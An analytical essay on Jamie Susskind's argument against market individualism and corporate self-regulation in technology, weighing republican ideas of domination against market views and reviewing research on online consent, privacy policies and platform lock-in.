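# Jamie Susskind's case against market individualism and self-regulation in technology

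## Susskind and the meaning of "market individualism"

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who writes about technology and politics. In his first book, *Future Politics*, Susskind (2018) asked what digital technology would do to power, liberty, democracy and justice. His second, *The Digital Republic* (2022), is about what the law should do in response. He argues there that democracies have left technology to consumer choice, to the "I agree" button and to companies' own good intentions, and that the owners of technology therefore hold power they need not answer for. His name for the outlook behind this arrangement is market individualism. He sets against it digital republicanism, the view that law should reduce unaccountable power over people, including the power of those who control technology. (The word "republican" here refers to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, and has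 nothing to do with the US Republican Party.)

### Code as power

Susskind starts from the premise that software gives power to the people who write and own it. He explained why in *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast. People used to pay a fine for keeping a library book too long, but a film rented from Amazon disappears from the device when the rental ends. A driver rushing to hospital can break the speed limit and accept the penalty later, but a self-driving car might be programmed not to. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter blocked a link to a New York Post article about Hunter Biden, so tweets containing it would not send.

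The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar point about twenty years earlier, with an image that Susskind borrows. An ordinary law is like a door with a "do not enter" sign, which a person can walk through and then face the consequences, while code is like a locked door.

Susskind reasons that if software contains rules that users can't break, whoever writes the software governs the users to that extent. Unlike legislators, companies write these rules in private and for profit. They can also write different rules for different people. A car's software could allow a careful driver to go faster than a careless one, and a vending machine could charge more for a cold drink on a hot day. According to Khoo's (2023) review of *The Digital Republic*, Susskind describes the relationship between the companies that control such systems and the individuals who live with them as the defining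 political relationship of the present (p. 29 of the book).

Other writers hold much the same view. Suzor argues in *Lawless*, a book about how internet companies set rules, that they govern "through design choices that shape what is possible", though not in the way that nation states do. That qualification seems important, because a person whom Twitter blocked could still post the link elsewhere, and closing an app is easier than leaving a country. How much power code confers must depend on how hard the service is to do without, and Susskind's examples vary a great deal on this. An algorithm that helps decide who gets a job or a mortgage is much closer to government than Twitter's 280-character limit, which is a house rule. Susskind mentions both in Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022).

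### What market individualism consists of

Susskind thinks technology already has a governing philosophy, though people seldom state it. He described its parts in another interview, Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*.

Market individualism holds that society works best when people pursue their own interests, and that each person is therefore "the first and last line of defence" against misuse of technology. Susskind's example is notice and consent, the legal model in which a company may use personal data once it has told the person how and the person has agreed. He considers this process close to meaningless and calls the result the consent trap.

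Under market individualism, the state's job is to secure property and contracts, and not much else. Further regulation holds back innovation, so countries should compete to lighten the burden on companies. This leaves a large place for self-regulation, in which companies set their own rules and enforce them themselves, if at all. Social media platforms also operate as markets. They compete for people's attention, and the ideas on them compete like products, so whether an idea spreads depends on its popularity rather than its truth.

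Library Journal's review of *The Digital Republic* defines market individualism more briefly, as advocating "the least constrained pursuit of individual self-interest". This captures the ethic but omits the part about the state, which matters more for policy. It also makes the position sound more extreme than the one Susskind describes. He told Bristol Ideas that market thinking in the digital world is often uncontroversial and fine. He objects when a technology takes on an important democratic function and people still treat it as a market.

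Someone could accept some of these parts and reject others. For example, they could think that notice and consent protects people poorly and still believe that most new regulation would do more harm than good. The point about attention also differs from the rest because it describes how platforms work, while the others are beliefs about how to govern them.

### Consumers, citizens and payment for data

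Susskind was already contrasting consumers with citizens when *Future Politics* came out. He said in Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018) that people had "slipped into the habit" of looking at digital technology as consumers and needed to question it as citizens. While a consumer asks whether a service is good and what it costs, a citizen asks who makes its rules and whether they are good for public debate. In the Mishcon de Reya interview, he gave the consumer habit as one reason governments have regulated technology so little, alongside the industry's wealth, the slowness of regulators and the difficulty of the task. He told Bristol Ideas that these are social problems that only legislation and regulation can address, and he doesn't expect people to fix them by becoming more virtuous users.

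The contrast explains why Susskind calls the popular proposal that companies should pay people for their data "completely the wrong diagnosis". One person's data is probably worth little money, and in exchange people get Google and Facebook for free. That's a good bargain in economic terms, so anyone who sees the matter only in those terms will never find anything wrong with it. Susskind sees the harm as being to privacy, liberty and democracy. If a social media company sent every user a cheque each year, the users would be slightly richer, but the company would still hold the same data and write the same rules.

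Coyle (2022), in *The Public Option*, offers some support for both halves of this. She writes that people value digital services highly, at least as economists measure it, and that these services probably affect political discourse and choices. But she attributes the damage to companies' reliance on advertising, which leads them to promote whatever gets clicks. If she is right, the political problem has an economic cause, and the two are less separate than Susskind suggests. A payment large enough to make companies collect less data would also be a political remedy, though the payments he has in mind would be far too small to have that effect.

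In his Diplomatic Courier review, *Federalist papers for a digital world*, Joshua Huminski accepts the distinction but suspects that most people are content to be consumers and "probably do not care at all" that companies track and resell their behaviour. Susskind can answer that people may be subject to unaccountable power without minding it. Such indifference is a harder problem for his politics, since a democracy is unlikely to pass laws that few of its voters want.

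### Who believed it, and why

The Clinton administration came close to holding the philosophy Susskind calls market individualism. In 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for the commercial internet. Clinton directed the heads of all executive departments and agencies to follow the Framework's principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

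Under those principles, the private sector should lead, and governments should encourage self-regulation "wherever appropriate". Where law was necessary, it should follow a "decentralized, contractual model". On privacy, companies would disclose what they collected and consumers would then choose, which the officials expected to "stimulate market resolution of privacy concerns". One federal agency had recommended a voluntary scheme of notice and consent two years earlier. The principles thus include the individual, the limited state and the suspicion of regulation, but not the market for attention, although on harmful content the officials did prefer competing rating systems and filtering software to the kind of rules that governments impose on television. In a joint statement the following year, the United States and Australia asked for a "light touch" where regulation was necessary (White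 House, 1998).

The officials had sensible reasons. Online commerce was new, and they thought it might reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century" if governments didn't overregulate it. Business models were changing so quickly that a regulation would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. Governments had spent sixty years writing rules for telecommunications, radio and television, but those rules might not suit the internet.

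The administration also attached conditions, which summaries of its philosophy tend to omit. It considered protecting consumers from fraud a proper job for government, and it accepted that electronic payments might need regulation in the longer term, as might the collection of data from children. If industry failed to protect privacy, it wrote, "we will reevaluate this policy." Its approach seems to have rested more on an expectation about how companies would behave than on fixed principle.

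Adam Thierer, then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, held the view with fewer reservations. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) praises the Framework as "succinct and bold" and argues that governments should by default allow people to try out new technologies and business models. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to justify doing so.

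Thierer's best evidence is the early internet, whose operators prohibited commercial use until the early 1990s. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending commercial or political email over ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people behind the restriction meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing. Online shops, search engines, blogs and social networks appeared after the ban ended. He concludes that the harm done by a prohibition is hard to see because it consists of things that nobody got to build.

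He also argues that people learn by trial and error and usually adapt to technologies that alarmed them at first. In his view, education, social norms, voluntary self-regulation and existing law generally deal with problems better than new rules from above. He says data collection pays for services that are cheap or free, and that critics have "almost never substantiated" the harms they allege. He makes exceptions where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His position has changed little since. He made the same case on a podcast covered in RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025), and the think tank that now employs him, the R Street Institute (2026), still uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" to describe his work.

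The term "market individualism" fits only part of Thierer's position. His most basic reason is that nobody knows enough to plan innovation, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. That would hold even if everyone were generous. He also wouldn't accept that he had forgotten the citizen, since he says he wants people to benefit from open technology "as both citizens and consumers".

The real disagreement, I would suggest on Susskind's behalf, would be over which harms count.

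Thierer advises against precaution where a harm is intangible or it's unclear when it would arrive. Susskind is worried about harms of this sort. He told Bristol Ideas that if social media platforms together erode the quality of democracy, the damage to any one person may be impossible to express in money. Thierer's test would almost never justify making a rule in advance to prevent a slow decline in public debate. But on Susskind's account, proof of individual injury may never come, even if regulators wait for it.

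Neither side has conclusive evidence about regulation's effect on innovation. The ARPAnet story shows that banning commerce did a lot of harm, but we can learn little from it about milder rules. Susskind replies that it's a fallacy to treat regulation and innovation as opposed, since minimum standards can push companies to compete to beat them, and people trust a restaurant more when it has a hygiene certificate. He also cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, because common rules make it easier for companies in different countries to do business. These arguments are mostly analogies. Khoo, who also favours regulating large technology companies, calls the GDPR a "behemoth that can hardly be implemented". Susskind concedes that bad regulation harms innovation.

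### The "mild West"

Susskind argues that plenty of law applies to technology, but that much of it is weak and some of it strengthens the companies it ought to restrain. He titled one chapter of *The Digital Republic* "The Mild West" because he disagrees with the description of the internet as a wild west, which is common among people who want more regulation. The Irish Times review of the book quotes him calling this body of law "a baroque entanglement". According to the reviewer, Susskind thinks that large companies comply with such rules easily while small ones, which lack large legal teams, struggle, and that this harms competition.

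Thierer could use the same observation. He complains that established companies exploit fears about new technology to protect their older products, and if compliance costs favour large firms, that is at first sight a reason to have fewer rules. Susskind must also argue that better rules would restrain large firms without crushing small ones. His proposals at least aim at this, since he would fit a company's duties to its power.

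Susskind's example of a law that entrenches power is Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996. It protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and also protects their decisions to remove posts. If a user defames someone, the victim can generally sue the user but not the platform. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that no immunity this broad exists in Europe or the United Kingdom, and that platforms no longer need it as much as they might have in the late 1990s. Thierer believes that today's internet "likely would not exist" without it. Both could be right, since platforms could have needed the immunity to get started and need it less now.

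The argument over repeal has continued. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, concludes that Congress must repeal the law because it harms children and democracy. Sidley (2025), in *Crossed Wires*, dismisses the call for repeal as "legislative cosplay".

Section 230 strongly supports part of Susskind's claim. The state granted platforms this immunity, and without it the courts would have applied ordinary liability law to them. That is awkward for Thierer, who elsewhere recommends the common law, which judges develop case by case, as a better remedy than new regulation. Section 230 is weaker evidence that the rules favour large firms over small ones, because it covers a hobbyist's forum as well as Facebook, and the hobbyist would have more trouble paying for a lawsuit.

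## The philosophical argument against relying on choice and goodwill

Susskind doesn't need to show that technology companies treat people badly. His case for regulating them rests on an old idea about freedom, and it goes in four steps:

1. A person is unfree while someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that someone behaves well.
2. The owners of important digital technologies have this power over the people who use them or live with them.
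3. Consumer choice and the owners' good intentions leave the power in place.
4. The law should therefore make the owners answerable for it.

Susskind's account of code as power supplies the second step. The others need more argument.

### Why a kind master is still a master

Khoo's review of *The Digital Republic* traces the book's idea of freedom to Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive republican thought. Republicans think a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, which would make the slave free for as long as the master stayed kind.

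Pettit calls the master's position domination, which he defines as the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will" in another person's choices (quoted in *Exit Left*, Taylor's 2017 book about markets and republican freedom). Taylor adds that people in the weaker position tend to become anxious and to flatter whoever has power over them, so the power can do damage even when nobody uses it.

Interference can also occur without domination. In Pettit's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the friend is interfering but not dominating, because the drinker asked for this.

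Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, argues that a platform that can exclude users or change its algorithms as it likes may make them less free even if it never does so. The paper also argues that a search engine can rank results without making anyone less free, provided people have safeguards and can contest what it does.

Susskind said in the Democracy Paradox interview that republicans wanted an end to kingship and slavery, not nicer kings or kinder slave owners, and that in the workplace they wanted rights and not just nicer bosses. These cases differ more than he acknowledges. Abolition ended the relationship between master and slave, while labour law leaves the boss in place and limits what the boss can do. His proposals for technology are mostly like labour law.

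The argument doesn't depend on evidence about harm. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), a law review article, classes the complaint about domination as a moral one, which applies even if platforms don't change how their users behave. A study finding that social media is harmless would therefore not refute Susskind. But the argument can't determine how much prosperity or convenience a government should give up to reduce domination, and someone who cares only about results has little reason to accept its first step.

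### "The idea of Elon Musk"

Musk's purchase of Twitter illustrates Susskind's argument. In 2022 Musk told the US securities regulator that free speech was a "societal imperative" and that Twitter wouldn't serve it unless he took the company private and transformed it. Commentators asked whether he understood free speech and would run the site well. Susskind wrote *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy* during the bid, and he thought they should be asking why anyone was allowed that much power over the site at all.

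Musk took over that October. Hoeksema recounts that Musk fired about half the staff, turned the badge that marked an account as authentic into a paid subscription, and restored accounts that Twitter had banned, including Donald Trump's. The company blocked links to Mastodon, a rival service, and briefly suspended several journalists. In 2024 Musk endorsed Trump for president while owning one of the main places where Americans argued about the election.

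Many people liked these changes, and many others, probably with different views, had liked the previous management's decision to block the New York Post's article about Hunter Biden. Susskind's objection applies to both episodes because in each case whoever controlled Twitter could act without answering to its users. "The problem is the idea of Elon Musk", he told Bristol Ideas, by which he meant relying on one private individual's wisdom and goodwill for the health of democratic debate. A better owner wouldn't solve this, because nobody can know how that owner will behave later or who will come next.

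Owners do sometimes consult their users. In December 2022 Musk asked Twitter's users whether he should step down as its head and promised to abide by the result. Users cast more than 17 million votes, 57.5% of them in favour of his resignation. He stepped down as chief executive the following May but remained the company's owner.

In 2012 Facebook had held a more formal vote on its new policies. At least 667,000 users took part, and 88% voted against. According to Susskind's essay, the company replied that the result would bind it only if 30% of all users voted, or more than 300 million people, and it later stopped holding such votes. Musk kept his promise and Facebook overrode its users, but in both cases the owner had decided whether to hold a vote and what effect it would have.

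Musk's power always had some limits. Twitter let the journalists back after widespread criticism and another poll. When Musk announced that "the bird is freed", a European commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied within hours that in Europe it would fly by European rules. Chatham House's *Democratic infrastructure must not be owned by the few* (2022) describes the exchange and notes that platforms can be fined up to 6% of global revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act. Hoeksema points out that the Act also lets users challenge the decisions of very large platforms.

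If those rules work, Musk's power over a user in Paris is less arbitrary than his power over a user in Texas, though he owns the same company in both places. Susskind mainly objects to owners having arbitrary power over users, so the phrase "the idea of Elon Musk" is a little misleading, because it suggests that he objects to anyone owning a large platform.

### Four principles and a list of remedies

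Susskind's interviewer at Bristol Ideas listed the four principles that the book sets out for a digital republic:

- Preservation: the democratic state must survive.
- Domination: the law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology.
- Democracy: powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them.
- Parsimony: the state shouldn't become too powerful in the process.

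Susskind illustrates the democracy principle with Holocaust denial, which is unlawful in France but lawful in the United States. He sees no reason why American norms should govern what French people may post, or why a European court should decide for Americans. He therefore prefers national rules to a global regime. He limits his argument to democracies with the rule of law.

Susskind expects that if the EU and the US set good standards, the rest of the world will follow, as German carmakers did when California limited emissions. People elsewhere would then live under rules they had no part in making, and it's hard to see how that fits the democracy principle.

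His remedies vary with the technology. Legally enforceable standards would set what a product or platform must achieve and leave the company to work out how. Some products would need testing and certification, and senior people in the industry would owe personal duties, as pharmacists do. New regulators would inspect systems, and people could appeal against important decisions that algorithms make about them. If someone credibly accused a company of discrimination, the company would have to show that its system was lawful. Antitrust authorities could consider media diversity and the concentration of power as well as economic harm. Citizens' panels of five to 500 people would hear evidence on questions such as whether a technology merger should go ahead.

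Cohen, in his New York Times review, *Bringing the Internet under control*, likes the audits and certification but can't imagine fellow subway passengers working out how to tax data processing. Charles Arthur's objection, in his Guardian review of *The Digital Republic*, is better. After a citizens' panel has finished, politicians still have to choose between doing nothing, legislating and regulating. Susskind accepts that panels would only supplement the legislature. Panels might still change what the legislature chooses, and he cites Ireland's use of one on abortion.

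### Is it enough to be able to leave?

Taylor accepts Pettit's idea of freedom but thinks republicans have underrated markets. In *Exit Left*, he argues that the best protection from arbitrary power is a real ability to go elsewhere. A woman who can divorce easily and find work needn't put up with an abusive husband, and a worker with other job offers needn't put up with an abusive foreman. Often nobody has to leave, because the husband or foreman takes complaints more seriously when he knows the woman or worker could go. Taylor quotes Adam Smith on the tradesman who has a hundred or a thousand customers and so isn't "absolutely dependent" on any one of them.

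Pettit grants part of this. As Taylor notes, he has written approvingly of Smith's belief that markets could reduce dependency, a theme of Pettit's article "Freedom in the Market", but he also favours laws against monopoly.

This is a serious objection to Susskind's third step. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell someone sweets for no reason, but this hardly matters if there's another shop next door. The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls such cases "cheap domination". He would reserve the word domination for power that makes people lose much more by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating. Hoeksema doubts that this draws a clear line, but how much people lose by refusing seems the right thing to ask about.

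Taylor's argument doesn't support market individualism, however. He thinks exit works only if it is legal, affordable and harmful to the person who would abuse the power. He wants the state to create these conditions through measures such as aggressive antitrust enforcement and a basic income.

Leaving a digital service is easiest when there's a close substitute and the user needs nothing from other users, as with a search engine. Hoeksema reports on the legal scholar Pinar Akman's survey of consumers in several countries, which found that most already switched between platforms or used several at once, and that a significant number had given some up altogether. This is good evidence that not everyone is stuck. But most of those surveyed didn't know how Google and Facebook make their money, so they couldn't leave in protest at those companies' business models.

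Leaving a social network is harder because the user's contacts stay behind. It's even harder for delivery drivers and content creators, who need platforms to earn a living. The owner can also make leaving harder, as Twitter did when it stopped users from linking to Mastodon. Losing one user barely affects a large platform, so Taylor's third condition fails unless many people leave together.

Some people affected by a technology have no account to close. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that Facebook had patented a system for judging whether people would repay a loan from their friends' credit records. The customer for such a system would be the lender. An applicant it marked down could try another bank, but that wouldn't help if the other bank used the same system.

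Even a successful exit protects a person only as a consumer. Someone who closes their Twitter account still lives in a country whose politicians and journalists argue on Twitter, and has to accept the result of its elections. This seems to be Susskind's best reply to Taylor. Taylor accepts that young children lack the judgement to use exit responsibly and need direct protection, an exception that matters a good deal for social media.

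The third step is too general, because choice removes much of a company's power when customers can easily replace it. The case for new law is weaker for such companies. Susskind partly agrees, since he told Bristol Ideas that the best remedy for unaccountable power is sometimes to break it up.

### Inequality, experiment and politics

Khoo finds Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about the state and thinks non-domination is too abstract to deal with inequality. Her review cites an Oxfam estimate that 26 people held as much wealth as half of humanity. She also argues that republican ideals have often served elites and empires, and that poor people and others who suffer discrimination don't invoke Pettit's version when they seek liberation.

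The historical point is only partly fair. Hoeksema describes how American labour activists used republican ideas against employers in the late nineteenth century, and Mary Wollstonecraft had earlier applied similar ideas to the position of women.

Khoo's argument about money is stronger. Musk could buy Twitter because he was extremely rich, and a law that made platforms answerable would leave him rich enough to buy something else. Republican theory can address this, since Taylor supports a basic income on republican grounds, but Susskind's remedies mostly target how people use technology rather than who can afford to own it.

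An argument about protecting people from power can also leave out what they do with technology. Online spaces let people try ways of living that their home town might not tolerate. Republican freedom helps them in one respect, because a community is insecure if a platform owner can shut it down at will. But compulsory certification could stop people from building such spaces, especially if they have little money, and Thierer would say that nobody would know which spaces had never been built.

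In his Diplomatic Courier review, Huminski calls politics the elephant in the room because Congress is gridlocked, lobbyists are entrenched and many legislators barely understand current technology. Left and right agree that something is wrong, but the left blames monopolies and misinformation while the right blames Section 230 and the hidden suppression of posts. *Digital Domination* (2025), which shares Susskind's republican premises, adds that platforms operate across borders and change too quickly for existing state institutions to hold them to account.

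This affects the fourth step, though not the claim that people are unfree. Saying that the law must act is little use if no legislature will pass the law. But Huminski's evidence is mostly American, and Europe has legislated. Khoo also reports that the book includes a proposal to expose and prosecute corporate lobbying (p. 243).

### Would the power just move to the state?

Susskind shares this worry. He writes in his essay that the Romans feared both *imperium*, unaccountable power held by the state, and *dominium*, the same power in private hands. He told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he would want is a law that only moved unaccountable power from corporations to governments, so he would keep the state out of decisions about individual posts or users. Parliament would set social aims, and platforms would need adequate systems for meeting them.

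One of Susskind's examples is a duty to have adequate systems for removing misinformation about vaccines, with the regulator as the final judge of whether they are good enough. He admits that "adequate" is a vague test, as many legal tests are. The difficulty is that a company that fears a large fine will probably remove whatever it thinks the regulator dislikes, so an official could influence individual posts without ordering their removal. Cohen sees "Orwellian overtones" in another of the book's proposals, under which moderators could be fined or disqualified, and thinks Americans would never accept it.

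Taylor objects to this kind of discretion in general. Officials need it to decide where power is being abused, but they can misuse it to make money, benefit their own class or promote an ideology.

Simpson (2017) goes further in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, arguing that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual, so nobody can be wholly free in Pettit's sense. This would defeat a promise to end domination, but Susskind promises only to reduce it, and one arrangement can still be much better than another.

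The parsimony principle therefore doesn't answer the fear by itself, because it only states an aim. Whether a law achieves that aim depends on details such as how narrow the regulator's task is and whether a court can overrule it. Some of Susskind's remedies serve the aim better than others. A right to appeal against an algorithm's decision takes power from the company and gives most of it to the person affected. Antitrust enforcement leaves officials free to choose their targets, as Taylor concedes, but it can also give people more alternatives. Licensing is the riskiest, because an official who can keep a product off the market has power over everyone who wants to make one.

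## Consent to terms and conditions, tested by surveys and experiments

People usually have to click "I agree" before joining a social network, and the company can then treat the click as permission for whatever its terms contain. Susskind calls this the consent trap, and researchers have tested several parts of it.

The argument bundles a number of claims together. He made most of them in his interview with Democracy Paradox:

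- Almost nobody reads the terms.
- Those who read them don't understand them.
- Those who understand them learn little, because the terms are so vague.
- Nobody can negotiate.
- The harm often falls on society, and not only on the person who agreed.

Susskind concludes that consent entrenches the power it should check. A shorter notice might get more people to read it, but they still couldn't negotiate the terms. In a passage that Khoo quotes in her review of *The Digital Republic*, he says that even a trained lawyer with "an insatiable lust for reading boring legal documents" couldn't consent in any meaningful way (p. 109), so if he is right, better notices won't fix the problem.

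### Does anybody read the terms?

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to join it. Of these students, 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Those terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

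The same researchers, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, ran a similar test in June 2017 on 500 Americans aged 50 or over. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), they report that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Yet in a 2019 Pew survey, 65% of people over 50 said they read such policies, so surveys that ask people whether they read them are weak evidence of what they do.

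NameDrop was made up for a survey, and people might be more careful when something is at stake, though probably not much more. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007, of whom fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. That seems too few to support the argument, sometimes made by economists, that a few careful readers protect everyone else because companies need to keep them as customers. All of this fieldwork is at least nine years old, but companies still use the kind of sign-up box it tested.

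### The 76 working days

The best-known number in this debate is often wrong. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. A typical policy on a popular site had 2,514 words, and they assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. They put the number of sites at 1,462 a year. So:

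- 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy
- 10 minutes × 1,462 sites ≈ 244 hours a year
- 244 hours ÷ 8 hours a day ≈ 30 working days

New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) correctly reported the estimated time needed to read privacy policies as about 250 hours, or 30 working days. But TIME's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* repeated the much larger figure of 76 days from The Atlantic, and New Zealand's privacy regulator gives both numbers in *Have you read your privacy policies*, as if they were separate findings. The TIME passage contradicts itself, because its national total of 53.8 billion hours comes to 243 hours for each of the 221 million Americans then online.

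To reach 76 days, each policy would have to take 25 minutes. McDonald and Cranor did find that people needed 23 or 24 minutes to answer five questions about a policy of typical length, so perhaps someone used that figure instead. (Their own conclusion adds to the confusion, because it says 201 hours where their table says 244.)

The estimate of 30 days is itself uncertain. McDonald and Cranor knew of no study that measured how many sites people visit in a year, so they extrapolated from a month, using the rate at which people return to the same sites from week to week. People probably return to the same sites more over a year than over a month, which would make the estimate too high. But someone who compared rival sites' policies before choosing, as people are supposed to do under the theory of notice and consent, might need twice as long. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*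 (Tkacik, 2017) reports that even Cranor, who studies these policies, doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them. The exact figure hardly matters for Susskind's purposes, because a month is already absurd and people who skip the reading are behaving sensibly.

### What a careful reader would learn

McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, say that most policies require a college reading level. That supports Susskind's claim about ordinary readers, but it doesn't show that a lawyer would fail to understand them.

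In an extract from his 2025 book *On Privacy and Technology*, published on his TeachPrivacy blog, the law professor Daniel Solove says that he has studied privacy for 25 years and still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about his own data. To judge the risk of dealing with one organisation, he would have to question its engineers and examine its security, its algorithms and the data behind them, then do the same for thousands of others. This is testimony, not an experiment, but it identifies a problem that legal training can't solve, which is that the terms don't contain the information a reader needs.

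Susskind's example of vagueness is the phrase "we may share your data with third parties". EU law already requires more detail than that, because consent is invalid unless the notice names every organisation that will process the data. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found that among the British websites they studied that listed these organisations, the median number was 315. Where sites also described them, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. Notices are apparently either too vague or too long to read, and it's hard to see how a useful one could avoid both problems.

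The terms may also change after a user has agreed to them. Lemley's *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (2025) cites a study of 90 consumer genetics companies, all of which reserved the right to change their privacy policies unilaterally.

### Take it or leave it

An ordinary user can't negotiate with Google, but shoppers don't negotiate with supermarkets either, and competition still gives them decent prices. A defender of the market would say that competition could also give users decent terms.

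Lemley argues that companies have little reason to compete on their terms, because customers who can't easily find or understand terms won't choose between companies on that basis. He can buy a phone that runs Apple's software or Google's, but that doesn't mean either company will offer him a better contract. He cites some evidence against his own view. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found in 2008 that software sellers with market power didn't impose significantly worse terms than other sellers. Lemley replies that she studied software licences and that companies may be more aggressive online. Her result also fits his theory reasonably well, because if no customer looks at the terms, a small company has as little reason as a large one to improve them.

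The claim that consent entrenches power rests on legal analysis more than on experiments. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent makes individuals gather information, decide and bear the consequences, which in effect lets companies regulate. Lemley describes how courts in the United States regularly enforce terms that consumers haven't read, including clauses that stop them from suing or joining a class action. A customer who clicks "I agree" can therefore end up with fewer rights than the law would otherwise have provided. Sean O'Brien, who reviewed *The Digital Republic* for barristers in New South Wales, adds that the click gives a superficial sense of free choice, which masks the imbalance of power. This psychological claim is plausible, but the legal cases don't test it.

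### How much the buttons matter

Nouwens and colleagues also tested whether cookie banners record what people want. In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, they scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and found 680 that used one of five leading consent tools in a form their software could read. Only 11.8% of these sites met three minimum legal conditions: the user had to do something that clearly meant yes, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as agreement.

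They then gave 40 people in the United States, most of them students, a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page of a notice had no button for refusing, and fell by 8 to 20 points when the first page offered more detailed choices. The sample was small, but Nouwens and colleagues cite other research with a larger effect, in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already ticked.

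If a company can change a fifth of the answers by moving a button, the answers reflect the company's design much more than its users' wishes. This weakens the case for notice and consent as companies have practised it. But it also gives defenders of consent an argument, since someone who can design a banner to produce "yes" can presumably design a fairer one.

### When people do refuse

Many people refuse consent when they have the option. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, participants chose "reject all" in 34.1% of answers, even though two of the eight notices had no button for it on the first page.

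Apple's tracking prompt shows that asking for consent can have real effects. Since April 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt asks one question, and refusing is as easy as allowing. Analytics firms' estimates of the share of people who refuse range from about half to three-quarters or more, depending on the method. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year.

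Susskind's description of consent as a farce is therefore too strong as a general statement, since it fits a 7,000-word policy but not Apple's prompt. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue that digital consent is most valid when people seldom have to choose, can easily picture the harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. Apple's prompt doesn't clearly meet these conditions, as it appears in app after app. It probably works anyway because saying no requires very little knowledge. People can object to an advertiser having their data without knowing what the advertiser would do with it, and Apple doesn't let apps withhold features from those who refuse.

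Still, Apple decided on its own to give people this choice and could take it away, which is the kind of power Susskind calls domination.

### Harms that one person can't refuse

Better consent buttons don't help when the outcome depends on what everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students in 2023. They first asked how much students would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much it would be worth to students to have all the participants at their university give it up together. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, so the choices could have real consequences.

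The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that users wanted an average of $55 to leave on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Instagram followed the same pattern less strongly. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) put the figures at $47 to leave alone and $10 to have everyone leave. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which students valued whether they gave them up alone or everyone did, so a general dislike of technology or an oddity in the questions can't easily explain the result.

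Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) report in a policy brief that the students' most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a recent economic model that explains platform growth in a similar way. In it, "instigators" join early for visibility and status, while "resistors" dislike the platform but eventually join because they lose too much socially by staying away.

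The experiments show that a person can freely agree to use a service and still wish it didn't exist. These students most wanted everybody to leave, an option no consent form offers. But they were valuing whole platforms, and their valuations may have had little to do with personal data. The study therefore supports Susskind's point about individual choice, but it doesn't show that data collection harms society.

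Cofone (2023) argues in *The Consent Illusion* that companies draw inferences about people from information that others supplied, so one person's refusal to consent can't prevent the harm. Facebook's patent for judging borrowers by their friends' credit records is an example.

Consent thus fails for two kinds of reason. One is bad design, which explains why so many people accept tracking that they would refuse if asked plainly. The other is that people can't bargain, foresee what a company will infer from their data, or decide for their friends. Even a perfectly designed consent banner wouldn't fix these problems, and Susskind's remark about the lawyer seems right about them.

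### Duties that nobody has to agree to

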